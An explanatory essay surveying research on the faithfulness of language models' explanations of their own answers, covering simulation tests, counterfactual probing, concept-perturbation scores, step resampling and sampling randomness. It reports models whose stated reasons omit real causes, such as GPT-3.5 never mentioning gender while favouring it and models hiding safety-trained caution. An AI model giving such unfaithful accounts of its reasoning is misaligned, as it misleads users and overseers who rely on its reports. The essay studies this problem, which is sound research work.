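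The type of question affected how well participants predicted the model's answers far more than the explanation did. Many participants assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. That assumption is usually right when the new question only adds a few facts, but reversing an assumption in the question changes the answer about half the time. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that applied to the new question. Sometimes they distracted people. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and then wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers.

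As predictors, language models seemed to benefit much more than the students. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 points on average and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 15. But these predictors could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and explanations made them guess more often. In one condition, GPT-4.1 went from guessing on 59% of questions to 80%, and its overall accuracy rose from 49% to 69%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 83% to 87%. Even without that improvement, the extra guesses would have produced about 17 of the 20 points. The students had to guess every time, so their gain of 2 points is better evidence of what people learn. The language model's predictions also agreed with the students' only about 60% of the time, which makes it a doubtful substitute for them.

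### Which kind of explanation

The same two researchers then compared explanations that a model writes with explanations based on measurements of which parts of the input affected its answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small open models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. There were no human participants. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

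| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
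| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent version was much less useful than the stiff template that quoted a whole sentence, which is another sign that readable explanations are not necessarily informative.

Written reasoning also improved predictions, but much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about the model. When GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning and then predicted the other two models' answers, it still gained about 18 points, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama's. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that the passage contains nothing about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the next question was when that office was founded. GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but it did so using this fact about the passage and had learned very little about the model.

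In the earlier study, by contrast, explanations written before and after the answer were about equally useful. Those questions came without a passage, so reasoning could not help by pointing to the relevant part of one. Test scores are therefore hard to generalize from one task to another. A developer who wants to know whether explanations help customers would have to test them on customers' questions, with customers making the predictions.

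### Asking for the smallest change

A user can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for such explanations. In one task, the models used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers had each model judge all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer.

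When simply asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far too large. To change the answer from "below" to "above" $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Such a change works but doesn't show how much was needed, just as the applicant who needed an income of 32 would learn little from hearing that a million would have been enough.

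When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models made changes that were too small. In a task about predicting people's incomes, the share of proposals that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

o3 could tell perfectly which of several houses was closest to a given one, so arithmetic was not the main problem. The models seem not to have reasoned about how they themselves would answer. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own judgement, and it often wrote as though the question were about some other model. Instructing it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

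Newer, stronger models may do better than these. The comparison with a search program still applies to any model that answers from what it knows about house prices, because it hasn't tried each change on the actual system as the program does. A chatbot could do the same search if it were allowed to rerun itself. Users can also check a proposed change by submitting the altered case in a new conversation. A human valuer who claims "I would have said yes to a fourth bedroom" can't be checked this way, because they can't go back to judging the house for the first time.

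### Comparing stated reasons with measured causes

Reruns can also reveal a cause missing from a model's explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 runs, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

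To do this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and compare two quantities for every concept:

- *Effect:* how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes.
- *Mentions:* how often the explanations present the concept as a reason.

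The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. The effect is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers don't change. For the nurses, using the raw percentages and natural logarithms:

effect of gender = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The estimates are imprecise and the models are old, so the individual cases are more informative than the ranking. One medical question concerned a young woman with an eating disorder who had collapsed. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less effect.

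The method also revealed a kind of omission that nobody had reported on this task. When asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent, the models almost always replied that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models explained that the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, even though the description was no less ambiguous. Safety training had probably made the models cautious about judging people by their wealth, and their explanations didn't mention this.

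A model shown each pair of candidates in a new conversation doesn't remember the earlier pairs, whereas a human recruiter would and might notice what the experimenter was testing. But changing one concept at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same decision. For example, if a loan applicant has missed a payment and also has too low a credit score, removing the missed payment may not change the rejection. A truthful explanation that cites both would then look unfaithful.

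### Finding causes nobody suspected

The nurse experiment worked because the researchers already suspected that gender was a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for causes nobody had suspected. Their system runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real users. Another language model picks out odd behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

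In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had suggested a range different from the one the code produces. Someone who knows this can correctly predict that the names "upper" and "lower" will also lead to mistakes.

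Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that translate a network's internal values into words would help to predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than without them. Their output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools only observed the network, so Claude had to infer causes from what occurred together. The researchers had excluded tools that intervene on the network because using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

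### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can use the prediction test to train models as well as to evaluate them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) insert a cue into a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and a second model reads it and predicts how the first would answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. The model can still defer to professors, as long as it states this in its reasoning.

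This raised accuracy at detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points. Accuracy improved by only 2 points on ordinary altered questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The gain also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. The model can learn to mention a cue because it is a single, known influence, but an ordinary question may have many influences, and a short piece of reasoning can't cover them all.

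Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the narrower task of judging, after answering, whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on prompts from a different source and questions with planted cues, neither of which was in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. This is a serious limitation because a programmer who doesn't suspect the parameter names would never ask about them.

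*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes scoring explanations by how well someone else can predict the model from them. It gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a bad rule, but if the explanation were accurate, it would show a tester exactly where the model refuses too much or too little.

Training can raise such a score by changing either the explanation or the behaviour to fit the other. Changing the behaviour could be welcome if the stated rule is a good one, but it could also make a model simpler and worse. Hase and Potts partly guard against this by including the model's existing answers to the altered questions in the training data. Training with a language model as the reader could also produce explanations that only language models can use. In the first study by Hong and Roth, students gained very little from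 explanations that seemed to help the artificial predictors a great deal.

### Rerunning from one step of the reasoning

Nobody can replay a historical event with one thing changed, but researchers can restart a language model from any point in its written reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this to measure how much a single sentence matters:

1. *Choose a sentence.* Suppose a model working on a maths problem writes, "Let me check this another way."
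2. *Keep it.* The model continues from just after the sentence 100 times, and the researchers record the final answers.
3. *Replace it.* The model starts again 100 times from just before the sentence, and writes whatever comes next.
4. *Discard near copies.* If the new sentence means the same as the old one, that run doesn't count as an alternative.
5. *Compare the final answers.* If 90% are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence made a large difference.

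They found that the most important sentences tended to be ones that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Sentences that carry out a calculation often matter less, because the plan has already made them likely.

Researchers can remove a step from a language model's reasoning and rerun the same model many times from that point to see how often each outcome follows. People can't do this with their own thoughts. Someone who wonders how an argument would have gone without its third step already knows the conclusion and can imagine only a few of the ways it might have continued.

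The method can still underestimate a step's importance. If the model usually thinks of the same check two sentences later, removing the first mention will barely change the answers. The reruns also measure how a sentence affects the text that follows, not whether it accurately describes the computation inside the network. They take a lot of compute, since testing every sentence in a chain of 100 requires thousands of continuations.

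### Keeping the luck the same

All of these experiments compare how often something happens with and without a change. They need many runs because language models choose their words partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore not treat a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. But a user may want to know why they got one particular answer, and average rates can't settle that.

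Suppose a chatbot that decides on loans approves 40% of the time when an applicant's income is 28 and 60% of the time when it is 32. To choose, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves if the number is below the probability of approval:

| Random number | Income 28 | Income 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Approved | Approved |
| 0.5 | Refused | Approved |
| 0.9 | Refused | Refused |

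The second applicant would have got the loan with the higher income, and the third would not. Of all the applicants refused at 28, one third (0.2/0.6) would have succeeded at 32, because their random numbers were between 0.4 and 0.6. Fresh reruns would show only that the approval rate rises from 40% to 60%. An engineer can answer the question for one applicant by saving the random number and reusing it. Pearl's first step, inferring the hidden facts of the case, becomes unnecessary because the computer has recorded them. Nobody could recover the passing mood or stray thought that decided a close case for a human loan officer.

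But the answer depends on how the software turns a random number into a word. Suppose it lists the more likely word first. At an income of 28, it refuses if the number is below 0.6 and otherwise approves. At 32, approval is more likely, so it approves if the number is below 0.6 and otherwise refuses. The approval rates are still 40% and 60%, but now every applicant with an income of 28 would have received the opposite decision at 32, even those who were approved. Both programs have the same probabilities, and nobody could distinguish them using only records of their decisions at a single income.

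Researchers can avoid such odd reversals with the Gumbel-max rule, which draws a separate random number g for each possible word and picks the word with the highest total:

log P(word) + g(word)

If the researcher changes the prompt but keeps the same numbers, the choice can switch to a new word only if that word has become more probable relative to the old one. For the loans, this again gives one third. This method is a sensible convention for the experiment, but the chatbot that a customer used may have followed a different one.

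Reruns are also harder to interpret when answers are long. Once the two versions differ by a word, the remaining random numbers apply to different sentences. A number used to pick between "approve" and "refuse" in the original may be used to pick between "the" and "a" in the rerun. The rerun still shows exactly what that software would have written with those numbers, but after a paragraph or two there is little more reason to treat it as what would have happened than any other run with the same change.
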